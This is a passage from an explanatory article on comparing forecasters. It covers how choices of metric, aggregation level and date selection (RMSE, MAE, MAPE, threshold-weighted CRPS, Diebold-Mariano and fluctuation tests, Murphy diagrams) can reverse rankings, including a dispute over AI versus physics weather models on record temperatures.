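| Total ranked on RMSSE instead of weighted MAPE | 1st of 19 | |
| Customers weighted by their volume of work | | 20th of 25 |

The total is much easier to forecast because individual customers' ups and downs largely cancel out. It moves by 7% of its average level in a typical month, while the median customer moves by 32%. A simple seasonal method does well on a smooth series, but it repeats last year's random spikes when it forecasts a single customer.

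This shows that the choice of metric can matter much less than the choice of what to forecast. It is not a ranking reversal as defined here, because the methods forecast different quantities. Islam and Mohammed also divided all 5,779 customers into groups by size and forecast each group's total with the same 19 methods. The table gives the rank of the firm's method under three ways of scoring.

| Number of groups | Customers per group | Median weighted MAPE | Mean RMSSE | Average rank |
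| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 17 |

Changing the score within a row moves the method by at most three places, while going down a column moves it by 12 to 14. Most of the fall in rank happens at the first split, when each group still has more than 1,000 customers. Assigning customers to groups at random delays the fall but doesn't prevent it.

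For individual customers, the best method depended on the metric. DeepAR, a neural network trained on all customers together, had the lowest mean RMSSE, while the pretrained TimesFM 2.5 had the lowest mean MASE. IMAPA, a method for products with irregular demand, had the best average rank. The firm's method ranked 22nd or 23rd on all three measures. DeepAR's lead is a little uncertain because it skipped about 10% of the forecasts, where customers had too little history for it to use.

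The pattern also appeared on public data when Islam and Mohammed applied a similar seasonal method to monthly M5 sales. By both RMSSE and MASE, the method ranked first of seven on total sales and last on single products in single stores. When five pretrained models were added to the comparison, it ranked second of 12 on the total and last on single products. On Australian tourism data, whose individual series are already smooth, it also fell from first of seven to last, but only one of the other six methods was significantly better, compared with all six on the M5.

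In the M5 competition itself, the best entries beat the benchmarks by the widest margin at the most aggregated levels and by only a few percent on single products. Islam and Mohammed explain that those entries were strong models trained on all the series, while their own test on M5 data used mostly simple methods. A method's rank therefore depends on its competitors as well as on the level of aggregation.

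They also report a reversal caused by a scaling mistake. For each customer, the firm averages the forecasts of the three methods that did best on earlier dates. Their first analysis found this rule much worse than always using the firm's standard method. They had divided the rule's root mean squared error by the baseline's mean absolute error, but every other method's by the baseline's root mean squared error, which is larger. With the same divisor for all methods, the rule's average RMSSE was 23.5% lower than the standard method's.

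## Can forecasters be judged on the turbulent dates alone?

Scoring the calm and turbulent dates separately, and ranking the forecasters on each, avoids deciding how much a crisis should count. But people usually pick the turbulent dates by looking at what happened, and a forecaster who always predicts a crisis does very well on the dates when one occurred.

Suppose weekly cases are normally 100 but jump to 800 in one week out of ten, and nobody can tell in advance which week it will be. One forecaster always predicts 170, the mean. An alarmist always predicts 800, and a third forecaster always predicts 100.

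| Forecast | RMSE, all weeks | Size of miss, normal weeks | Size of miss, jump weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 170 | 210 | 70 | 630 |
| 800 | 664 | 700 | 0 |
| 100 | 221 | 0 | 700 |

The forecast of 170 has the lowest RMSE overall but isn't the most accurate in either phase. The alarmist is by far the most accurate in the jump weeks, despite knowing nothing about when jumps occur.

### The forecaster's dilemma

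Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). If people judge forecasts only after an extreme event, always predicting disaster becomes a worthwhile strategy, and an honest forecaster looks bad.

They demonstrate it with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a forecaster can know in advance, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster reports the knowable part. The "extremist" also knows this part but always adds 2.5 to it. A third forecaster always reports the long-run average, 0.

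| Forecaster | MSE, all outcomes | MSE, largest 5% of outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's MSE is ten times the perfect forecaster's overall but lower on the largest outcomes. The predictable part of the outcome accounts for a third of its variance, so when the outcome is $y$, the perfect forecast is $y/3$ on average. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecaster's average forecast is 0.67, which is 1.33 too low. The extremist's is 3.17, which is 1.17 too high and so slightly closer.

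Even the best possible forecast will therefore look too low on dates that someone picked because the outcome was high. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether the forecast for that day was good. Picking dates this way explains some of the under-forecasting that signed errors show during epidemic waves and inflation surges, but probably not all of it, since forecasters also react late.

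The problem is smaller when outcomes are easy to predict. In the simulation, the perfect forecaster wins even on the largest outcomes once the unpredictable part is small enough.

Lerch and colleagues find the same dilemma in forecasts of US GDP growth from 1985 to mid-2011. They compared the forecasts using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is what WIS becomes when a forecaster gives every quantile instead of a few. A model whose uncertainty changes over time scored 0.292 for the current quarter, better than the 0.330 of a similar model with constant uncertainty. On the tenth of quarters with the weakest growth, the constant model scored better, 0.654 to 0.659, and its advantage was larger for forecasts a year ahead (0.870 to 0.970). As in Siliverstovs's comparison, the constant model's wider ranges probably helped it when only bad quarters counted.

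In the selected quarters, all four models tested seemed to forecast high inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which is implausible.

### Why multiplying the loss by a weight fails

Scoring only the jump weeks is the same as multiplying each loss by 1 in a jump week and by 0 in a normal one. A gentler weight might seem fairer, for example counting jump weeks nine times and normal weeks once. But then the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is

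$$\frac{0.9 \times 1 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 9 \times 800}{0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9} = 450,$$

even though the chance of a jump is still 10%. A forecaster who reports 450 has an RMSE of 350, compared with 210 for one who reports 170.

The same happens to probability forecasts. If a forecaster believes the outcome has density $f(y)$, and each score is multiplied by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, the best report is

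$$\tilde f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,f(y)}{\int w(z)\,f(z)\,dz}.$$

In the example, the forecaster believes the chance of a jump is 10% but gets the best expected score by saying 50%. MAPE has the same flaw in the opposite direction, because its weight of $1/y$ rewards forecasts that are too low.

### Choosing the phases in advance

One remedy is to define the phases by something known when the forecast was made. Giacomini and White (2006), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, propose a two-step rule for this. The first step tests whether current information helps predict which of two forecasts will have the lower loss. If it does, the second picks the forecast with the lower predicted loss.

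In the 24-week example, the latest known count is 100 when A and B forecast weeks 1 to 19 and higher when they forecast weeks 20 to 24. A has lower squared, absolute and percentage error in weeks 1 to 19, and B has lower error on all three measures in weeks 20 to 24. A user could therefore follow A when the latest count is 100 and B when it is higher.

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
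| A | 132.3 | 58.3 | 18.75% |
| B | 47.1 | 36.25 | 23.75% |
| A if the latest count is 100, otherwise B | 45.8 | 20 | 6.25% |

The combination beats both forecasters on every metric. Switching to B in week 19, when the wave actually began, would have lowered the RMSE further, to 41.8, but nobody could have known to do that. (The rule looks better here than it would in practice, because we chose it after seeing the same 24 weeks. A fair test would apply it to the next wave.)

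Giacomini and White's test examines the hypothesis that two forecasts have the same expected loss given what people knew at the time. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* shows that this hypothesis can't be true if the forecasters re-estimate their models on a moving window of data. That is a problem for the formal test, but it is still reasonable to compare average losses across phases that users can recognise in real time.

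Lerch and colleagues point out that grouping dates by the forecast itself is also sound. The alarmist forecasts a jump every week, so checking all the weeks with a jump forecast would reveal nine false alarms for every success.

### Giving more weight to a range of values

The other remedy keeps every date but changes which part of the forecast the score examines. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proposed in 2011, does this for forecasts that give a full probability distribution:

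$$\text{twCRPS} = \int_{r}^{\infty}\left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[y \le z]\right)^2 dz.$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be $z$ or less, and $r$ is a threshold chosen in advance. The score equals the ordinary CRPS computed after raising all values below $r$ to $r$, in both forecast and outcome. Forecasts that differ only below the threshold therefore get the same score.

In the jump example, the threshold is 400 cases. The honest forecaster now gives a 10% chance of 800 cases and a 90% chance of 100.

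| Forecast | Score, normal week | Score, jump week | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of a jump | 4 | 324 | 36 |
| Certain of a jump | 400 | 0 | 360 |
| Certain of no jump | 0 | 400 | 40 |

The alarmist still does best in the jump weeks, but false alarms in the other 90% of weeks now count against it, so the honest forecaster has the best average. When Lerch and colleagues used this score on their GDP forecasts, with the threshold set at weak growth, the model with changing uncertainty again did better (0.052 against 0.062 for the current quarter).

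A similar score exists for point forecasts and squared error, and its target is still the mean. *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts* (Loveday and Hertneky, 2025) describes a 2024 comparison of temperature forecasts by meteorologists and by an automated system. The two did not differ significantly on ordinary MSE, but the meteorologists were better at predicting extremes when scored with a threshold-weighted MSE.

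These scores work poorly when the threshold is so high that few outcomes exceed it. In the jump example, a ten-week test has a 35% chance of containing no jump. If so, the forecaster who ruled out a jump scores 0 and beats the honest forecaster, who scores 4. Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in simulations. When extreme outcomes were more common than a normal distribution implies, raising the threshold made their tests favour the forecast that underestimated their frequency. They also found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at detecting which forecast was superior.

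### When is it fine to split by outcome?

Splitting the dates by outcome is still a good way to explain a total score. The honest forecaster's average of 36 consists of 3.6 from normal weeks and 32.4 from jump weeks, so 90% of the loss comes from the jumps. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) splits scores for record-breaking weather this way. It divides both parts by the total number of cases, so they add up to the full score, and finds that some models' improvements came mainly from cases where no record was broken.

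Loss shares, cumulative loss differences and the recession tables of the previous section are all useful because they show which periods a forecaster's lead came from. But a forecaster who leads only in recession quarters could be a habitual pessimist, and we need the score over all quarters to find out.

### AI weather models and record temperatures

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether AI weather models can forecast record-breaking extremes, and much of the disagreement was about how to select the dates.

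In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with HRES, a high-resolution physics model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all land areas in 2020, the AI models mostly had the lower RMSE. They then kept only the cases in which temperature or wind speed broke the local record for that month, including 162,751 heat records. On these, HRES had the lower RMSE at nearly every lead time, and the AI models' errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. They concluded that AI models struggle to extrapolate beyond the weather in their training data.

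However, GraphCast's developers trained it to minimise squared error, so it forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes. The developers of Pangu-Weather and FuXi used absolute error, so those models forecast the median. Like the forecasts of 170 and 100, a mean or a median is nearly always too low on dates selected because a record was broken. HRES is a single simulation, which can be too high or too low. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that selecting observed records favours such a forecast. A workshop paper summarised in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) supports this. It found that the AI models predicted records less often than HRES did, so their errors on extremes were mostly misses, while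 those of HRES were mostly false alarms. A score based only on records that occurred counts the misses but not the false alarms.

To avoid this dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES and GraphCast on the cases in which both forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate. This is the best evidence in their paper of a real weakness in AI models, although it covers far fewer cases and only one such model.

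Biegert and colleagues instead converted each model's single forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical method and then applied the threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time they considered. They fitted the conversion on the test data itself, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain, not how accurate they are before conversion.

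Newer AI models produce many possible forecasts instead of one, so they need no conversion. Wessel and colleagues used 2022 land temperatures to compare two of them, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics ensemble (50 simulations with slightly different starting conditions) and a statistically corrected version of that ensemble. The Brier score in the table is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome, coded as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not.

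| Forecast | Records above every ensemble member | Records observed per record forecast | Brier score improvement on the physics ensemble, three days ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics ensemble | 39–45% | 1.48 | |
| Corrected physics ensemble | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

The first column counts only records that occurred, and by that measure the corrected ensemble looks as good as the AI models. This is probably because the ensemble forecast about 40% more records than occurred (second column). Both AI models beat it on the Brier score, which includes the false alarms.

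Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the physics ensemble and also found that the AI models were better on heat and cold records at almost every lead time. Their advantage on wind shrank for larger records and longer lead times. Physics models still do better on some kinds of extreme rain. Loveday and Hertneky compared GraphCast with a high-resolution US physics model over 32 months and found that the physics model predicted extreme rain better at short lead times.

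The ranking also depends on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's operational analysis, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that many studies use, contains 622,799, and only 317,268 records appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the same forecasts against ERA5, the physics ensemble beat both AI models on the Brier score for records three days ahead. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations instead, the AI models were ahead again, by 7% and 10% at that lead time.

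### Could the lead be luck?

Even when a comparison covers the right dates, the winner may have been lucky. The usual check is a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic. Let $d_t$ be A's loss minus B's loss on date $t$, $\bar d$ its average and $\hat\sigma$ its standard deviation. Then

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}}.$$

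If the two forecasters have the same expected loss, $t$ should be within about 2 of zero 95% of the time. The test works with any loss, so each metric has its own t-statistic.

In the 24-week example, the average difference in squared error is 15,281 in B's favour and the standard deviation is 41,086, so $t$ is about 1.82. The last column of the table allows for correlation between weeks up to two apart, using the same formula as the test for bias.

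| Loss | Ahead | t, treating weeks as independent | t, allowing for correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared | B | 1.82 | 1.31 |
| Absolute | B | 1.13 | 0.74 |
| Percentage | A | 0.65 | 0.42 |

None of these leads is significant at the 5% level. RMSE and MAPE rank the forecasters in opposite orders, but the data don't show that either forecaster would keep the lead in another 24 weeks. The two may still differ in accuracy, because a test on so short a period would miss most real differences.

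B's RMSE is about a third of A's, but the difference isn't significant because B's lead comes from a few weeks. If a forecaster's whole lead came from a single date, and losses were equal on all others, $t$ would be exactly 1 no matter how large the lead was. If the lead came equally from $k$ dates in a long test period, $t$ would be about $\sqrt{k}$, so it would take at least four such dates to reach 2.

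Those dates also have to be separate events. A is always a week late, so once a wave starts, it misses every week until the wave ends. The six turbulent weeks are therefore closer to one observation than to six, and the t-statistic of 1.31 is not far above the limit of about 1 for a lead from a single observation. By the same reasoning, a lead entirely from three recessions would have a t-statistic of at most about 1.7 if each recession counted as one observation.

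Large numbers of forecasts don't necessarily solve this. Wessel and colleagues ran 420 tests across models, scores, thresholds and lead times, and every test rejected the hypothesis that the model and the physics ensemble performed equally well. But as Zhang and colleagues note, one extreme event can break records in many neighbouring locations and so be counted many times. The tests are therefore strong evidence about the weather of 2022 but weaker evidence about other years.

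Correlation causes another problem with forecasts made several periods ahead. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that the estimated variance can then often be negative in small samples, which makes the t-statistic impossible to compute. Some estimators, including the one in the table, can't produce a negative variance.

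A significant lead for B would be evidence only about B's forecasts in this period, and the method behind them could still be the worse one. Diebold (2015) stresses in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not the models that produced them.

### When the lead changes over time

The average difference between two forecasters' errors can be close to zero because they were equally good throughout, or because each was better for part of the period. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, designed two tests for the second case. Their fluctuation test computes a statistic like Diebold and Mariano's on a window that moves through the test period, then checks whether the most extreme value is larger than chance would produce. Their one-time reversal test looks for a single, permanent change in which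 forecaster is better. Both tests divide the period by the calendar instead of by what happened, so they don't favour alarmists as selecting turbulent dates does.

For the 24-week example, take a window of 12 weeks and divide by the standard deviation from the full period. Positive values favour B.

| Loss | Weeks 1 to 12 | Weeks 13 to 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared | −0.05 | +2.63 |
| Percentage | −2.30 | +1.38 |

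The critical value for a window of half the test period is about 2.8, higher than the usual 2 because the test picks the most extreme of many windows. The test statistic doesn't reach it on either metric, even before allowing for correlation between weeks. On percentage error the lead clearly passes from A to B, but a single wave isn't enough to rule out chance.

The result can also depend on the length of the window. Krueger's software version accepts windows covering 10% to 90% of the test period. A short window can isolate a wave but contains few dates, while a long one averages the wave with the calm weeks around it.

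Rossi (2022) advises testing directly for changes in accuracy instead of changes in a model's parameters, because either can change without the other. A, for example, uses the same method every week, and only the behaviour of the series changes. The one-time reversal test doesn't suit epidemics or business cycles very well, because A would regain its lead as soon as cases levelled off. If calm and turbulent phases keep returning, a rule based on the latest count is more useful, and it can be tested again on each new wave.

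## Which metric should decide a comparison?

A significance test can show that a lead on one metric is probably not luck, but not that the metric was the right one. The right metric depends on how errors harm the person who uses the forecast. MAE fits if the harm is proportional to the size of the miss, RMSE if it grows with the square of the miss, and a relative measure if a miss matters only relative to the size of the quantity.

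### A hospital and a shop

Suppose the counts in the 24-week example are patients who each need a bed for a week, and the hospital staffs exactly as many beds as the forecast. If an empty bed costs as much as a missing one, MAE is the right metric, because the total cost is proportional to the sum of the absolute errors, which is 1,400 for A and 870 for B.

A missing bed usually costs more than an empty one. Over the 24 weeks, A was a total of 700 beds short and 700 over, while B was never short and 870 over. If a missing bed costs three times as much as an empty one, A's errors cost as much as 2,800 empty beds and B's as much as 870. A would be cheaper only if a missing bed cost less than a quarter as much as an empty one.

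The cost per bed may also rise with the shortage. The hospital might cover the first few missing beds with overtime, the next few by cancelling operations, and the rest by sending patients elsewhere. In that case a shortage of 400 costs far more than four times as much as a shortage of 100, and squared error is the closer match to the hospital's costs. B is better whether or not the cost per bed rises, and A's lower MAPE is irrelevant to this hospital.

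A shop's costs also usually depend on how many units the forecast is off by. Suppose demand for a product is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, 50 or 90, each unsold unit costs the shop £1, and each missed sale loses it £3. The table shows what happens if the shop orders the forecast that scores best on each metric.

| Metric | Forecast with the best expected score | Average cost if the shop orders it |
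| --- | --- | --- |
| MAPE | 20 | £68 |
| MAE | 30 | £54 |
| RMSE | 40 | £48 |
| The shop's own cost | 50 | £42 |

Each extra unit costs the shop £1 if it goes unsold and saves £3 if it sells, so the shop should keep adding units until there is a 75% chance that demand is covered. The metric that matches these costs is absolute error with shortfalls weighted three times as heavily as surpluses. Choosing a forecast by MAPE would cost this shop 62% more than choosing by its own costs.

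Many shops order the forecast plus safety stock. *Error measures* therefore recommends asking which forecast leads to less stock and fewer empty shelves, and notes that the answer also depends on how well the shop estimates the spread of future errors.

Relative error matters when users differ in size. Missing by 5 patients at a clinic that normally sees 20 may be as disruptive as missing by 50 at one that sees 200. But the planner knows each clinic's normal size in advance, and dividing errors by it doesn't change which forecast is best. Dividing by the outcome, as MAPE does, lowers the best forecast. In the 24-week example, dividing each absolute error by the previous week's count gives 18.75% for A and 25% for B, so A's lead on relative error doesn't come only from dividing by the outcome.

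### The dispute over RMSE and MAE

Environmental scientists have argued about these two metrics with little reference to costs. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, called RMSE an inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error. RMSE depends on the average miss, but also on how much the misses vary and on the number of observations. For example, errors of 2, 2, 2, 2 and errors of 0, 0, 0, 8 both have an MAE of 2, but their RMSEs are 2 and 4.

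Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) argue in the Earth-science magazine Eos that comparing models by RMSE lacks merit. They point out that RMSE can rise while MAE falls, and that RMSE often grows with the area or period studied because a larger sample is likely to contain more outliers. They also worry that policymakers who read RMSE as a typical error will think climate models are less accurate than they are.

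Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, replied that sets of errors with the same RMSE can have different MAEs, just as sets with the same MAE can have different RMSEs. If errors are unbiased and normally distributed, RMSE describes their whole distribution. In their simulations with a true spread of 1, RMSE was within 5% of that value for samples of 100 errors but ranged from 0.65 to 1.48 for samples of four. They also value RMSE's extra weight on large errors because it makes differences between models easier to see. They don't claim that RMSE is superior, and they recommend using several metrics.

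Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, considers the choice a false dichotomy that statisticians resolved long ago. If errors are independent and normal with spread $\sigma$, the probability of observing a given set of them is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2\right),$$

so the model with the lowest squared error is the one most likely to have produced the data. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the sum of absolute errors replaces the sum of squares and MAE identifies the most likely model. Hodson corrects both sides. Chai and Draxler were wrong to associate MAE with uniformly distributed errors, and although MAE is less sensitive to outliers, as Willmott and colleagues say, better measures exist for that purpose.

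The ratio of RMSE to MAE gives a rough check on the error distribution. It is about 1.25 for normal errors and 1.41 for Laplace errors. A's ratio is 2.27, so neither distribution fits its errors. Those errors also come in one cluster, which violates the assumption of independence. Hodson suggests transforming the data or building a more suitable error distribution in such cases.

Hodson's rule is a good way to choose a scientific model, but it doesn't account for what errors cost. A hospital whose costs rise with the square of a shortage should use squared error even if the errors follow a Laplace distribution. Willmott and colleagues are right about how to describe a typical error, since A's average miss was 58.3 cases and its RMSE of 132.3 would mislead a reader. That supports reporting MAE, but it doesn't rule out ranking by RMSE when large misses are disproportionately costly.

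Squared error has the practical advantage of splitting neatly into bias and variance. Robeson and Willmott (2023) developed a comparable split for MAE in *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*.

### Should anyone still use MAPE?

For over twenty years, critics have called for abandoning MAPE. Botchkarev cites a 2003 paper by Foss and colleagues, which concluded that MAPE was unreliable for selecting models and might have misled the whole field of software engineering. Hyndman and Koehler, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE as the standard for comparisons across series because common measures fail in ordinary situations. Tofallis objects that selecting by MAPE favours low forecasts.

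MAPE penalises over-forecasts more heavily than under-forecasts, though even specialists have confused the two. Hyndman later wrote, in *Errors on percentage errors* on R-bloggers, that his 2006 paper with Koehler had this backwards. That paper subtracts the forecast from the actual value, so over-forecasts are its negative errors.

The case for keeping MAPE is that people can understand a percentage without knowing the units or size of the series. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* acknowledges that most textbooks recommended it, and that others warned against it only in some circumstances. *Error measures* similarly treats the weight on small values as a problem to keep in mind, but not necessarily a reason to reject MAPE.

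The usual condition is that values stay far from zero, but the 24-week example shows that this isn't enough. Its series never falls below 100, and MAPE still reverses the ranking. What matters is how much the values vary. Let $G$ be the total number of cases by which B was closer on the dates when B was closer, and $H$ the same total for A. If the highest actual value is $r$ times the lowest, MAPE must agree with MAE that B is ahead whenever

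$$G > rH.$$

In the example, $G$ is 980 and $H$ is 450, a ratio of 2.2. The weekly counts varied by a factor of eight. If they had stayed within a factor of 2.2, MAPE could not have reversed the ranking with the same forecast errors.

MAPE is reasonable for a series like a country's monthly electricity use, which rarely doubles and which forecasters can predict fairly closely. It is a poor choice for epidemics, river flows or new products.

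### Two metrics with the same target can disagree

Choosing a target, such as the mean or median, rules out metrics that favor a different kind of forecast, but the remaining metrics can still produce different rankings. MAE and the mean absolute log error are both minimized by forecasting the median, yet in the 24-week example B has the lower MAE and A has the lower mean absolute log error.

The mean has just as many possible losses. Under mild conditions, every loss that rewards the mean has the form

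$$L(f,y) = \phi(y) - \phi(f) - \phi'(f)(y-f),$$

where $\phi$ is any convex function. Choosing $\phi(t)=t^2$ gives squared error, and $\phi(t)=-\ln t$ gives QLIKE.

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2020) shows that the ranking by MSE holds for every loss in the family, given enough forecasts, if one forecaster knows everything the other knows, both use correct models, and neither has to estimate anything from limited data. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the loss.

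When a model is incorrect, the best fit can depend on the loss. Suppose the outcome depends on the square of some variable, but the forecaster fits a straight line. No line fits everywhere, so the loss determines where the line fits best. In one of Patton's examples, the best slope is 2 under squared error, 1 under a loss that puts more weight on low forecasts, and 4 under one that puts more weight on high forecasts, even though forecasting the mean minimizes the expected value of all three losses.

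Differences in what forecasters know can also reverse their ranking. In another example, one forecaster can foresee frequent small shocks, the other can foresee a rare crisis, and both make the best possible use of what they know. The crisis forecaster ranks first under loss functions that give more weight to low outcomes, and the other ranks first under those that give more weight to high outcomes.

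Patton also compares one-year-ahead forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. Federal Reserve staff forecast best under squared error, followed by the Survey of Professional Forecasters and then the University of Michigan's survey of consumers. The order changes under losses that penalise over-forecasts more heavily than under-forecasts, or the reverse. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the changes in order show that the rankings are fragile, not that consumers forecast better than professionals.

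Patton concludes that organisers should announce the exact loss they will use, and that it should reward accurate forecasts of the feature of the distribution they want to know.

### Checking every loss at once with a Murphy diagram

Sometimes nobody can name a single loss function. A national weather service, for example, has many users, and the same forecast error affects them differently. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) developed a check for this situation, called a Murphy diagram, in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*.

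It uses a very simple loss based on a threshold $\theta$. Suppose a hospital opens extra capacity whenever the forecast is above $\theta$. The decision is wrong only if the forecast and the outcome fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and its cost is the distance from the outcome to the threshold:

$$S_\theta(f,y) = \begin{cases} |y-\theta| & \text{if } \min(f,y) \le \theta < \max(f,y),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

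Ehm and colleagues prove that every loss minimized in expectation by forecasting the mean is a weighted sum of these threshold losses. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, and QLIKE weights them by $1/\theta^2$. A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average threshold loss against $\theta$. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good under every such loss. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the loss.

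The table gives total threshold losses over the 24 weeks.

| Threshold | A | B | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 100 | 190 | A |
| 150 | 100 | 0 | B |
| 220 | 200 | 40 | B |
| 600 | 400 | 0 | B |
| 900 | 0 | 100 | A |

At a threshold of 110, B's calm-week forecasts of 125 would open extra capacity in 18 weeks that didn't need it. At 600, A's forecasts would both open and close it a week late. At 900, B's forecast of 960 would open it once when it wasn't needed.

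The full curves show A ahead for thresholds from about 105 to 125 and from 800 to 960. B is ahead almost everywhere else between 100 and 800, which is why it wins on both squared error and QLIKE. A loss that weights thresholds by $1/\theta^5$ puts A ahead by about 6%, but few users need that weighting, so B is the better choice for most people who want a mean forecast.

In real comparisons, the ranking of two forecasts sometimes depends on the threshold and sometimes doesn't. Ehm and colleagues found that the loss curves for professional and consumer inflation forecasts cross, with professionals ahead at low thresholds and consumers at high ones. For the probability of a US recession in the current quarter, professionals had a lower loss than a model based on interest rates at every threshold over 186 quarters, though the difference was statistically significant only at low thresholds. *Comparing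 Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2020) provides tests that cover a whole family of losses at once.

Similar diagrams exist for medians and other quantiles, but each covers only one target, so you can't use one to choose between a mean forecast and a forecast designed for MAPE.

### Where the alternatives put the weight

Businesses most often replace MAPE with the weighted MAPE (WAPE) from the first section. It equals the average of the percentage errors weighted by actual values, so weeks and products with high actual values count most. *Error measures* notes that a firm could instead weight products by cost or profit margin.

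If a firm computes WAPE separately for short windows and then averages the results, windows with low sales get more weight than they would in a single WAPE for the whole period. With one date per window, the average is the same as MAPE.

| Measure | Dates that count most | How series of different size count | Ahead in the 24-week example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WAPE | Large misses in units | Large series dominate if pooled | B |
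| MASE | Large misses in units | About equally, relative to a past baseline | B |
| RMSSE | The largest misses, even more strongly | About equally, relative to a past baseline | B |
| Mean absolute log error | Large misses as a ratio | About equally | A |
| Mean squared log error | The largest ratios, even more strongly | About equally | B |

None of these replaces MAPE for every purpose. A retailer worried about total stock could use WAPE, and one that wants every product forecast equally well could use MASE. A health agency that cares about growth rates could use the absolute log error if counts aren't close to zero.

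### A procedure for reporting a comparison

1. Name the use and the target. For the hospital, this might be "staffing beds, where a missing bed costs three times as much as an empty one", which makes the target the 75% quantile. If forecasters have already reported means or medians, score them by a metric with that target.

2. Fix the metric and the test dates before seeing any results, and tell the forecasters. Ehm and colleagues praise the Kaggle contests for doing this. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes papers that score every method by MAE but train only their own method to minimise it, which is unfair to the others.

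3. Report a simple baseline. Armstrong's *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* cites a 1984 study of five-year forecasts for 98 consumer products, in which assuming no change was as accurate as any of the other five methods. In the 24-week example A is the baseline, and B's MAE is 38% lower.

4. Show how much of the result comes from the largest dates. Weeks 21 and 22 supply 79% of B's lead in squared error, so a reader can see that the RMSE ranking depends mostly on one peak.

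5. Report the signed error for each phase, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall figure, as A's do.

6. State whether the ranking survives a second metric, and explain any reversal. In the example, B's lead on RMSE survives a switch to MAE but not to MAPE.

### Doesn't this invite people to pick the flattering metric?

Someone selling forecast A could quote its MAPE and mean error, while someone selling B could quote RMSE and MAE. The risk of this selective quoting grows with the number of metrics. If two forecasters were equally good and three metrics ranked them independently at random, each forecaster would have an 87.5% chance of leading on at least one metric. Real metrics are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 50%.

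Reporting a single metric doesn't remove this risk, because an analyst can calculate ten and publish only the most favorable. The procedure reduces the risk by naming the deciding metric in advance. The analyst also chooses a second metric in advance and reports it whatever it shows. The second metric can't change the winner, but reporting it alerts readers whose costs from forecast errors differ from those of the intended user.

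Hodson raises a different objection, that presenting both RMSE and MAE is unnecessary and potentially confusing if the evidence clearly favours one error distribution. Patton warns that averaging performance over several measures can hide a real advantage on the measure that matters. These are good reasons not to combine metrics into an overall score. But a reader who sees only the RMSEs of 132.3 and 47.1 can't tell that A was exactly right in 18 of the 24 weeks.

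Choosing the metric in advance gives less protection against a biased comparison when the forecasters have a track record. An analyst who knows that forecaster A does well in calm periods can pick MAPE before the test begins and be fairly sure that A will win. The choice therefore needs a justification that others can check, based on what forecast errors cost the user.
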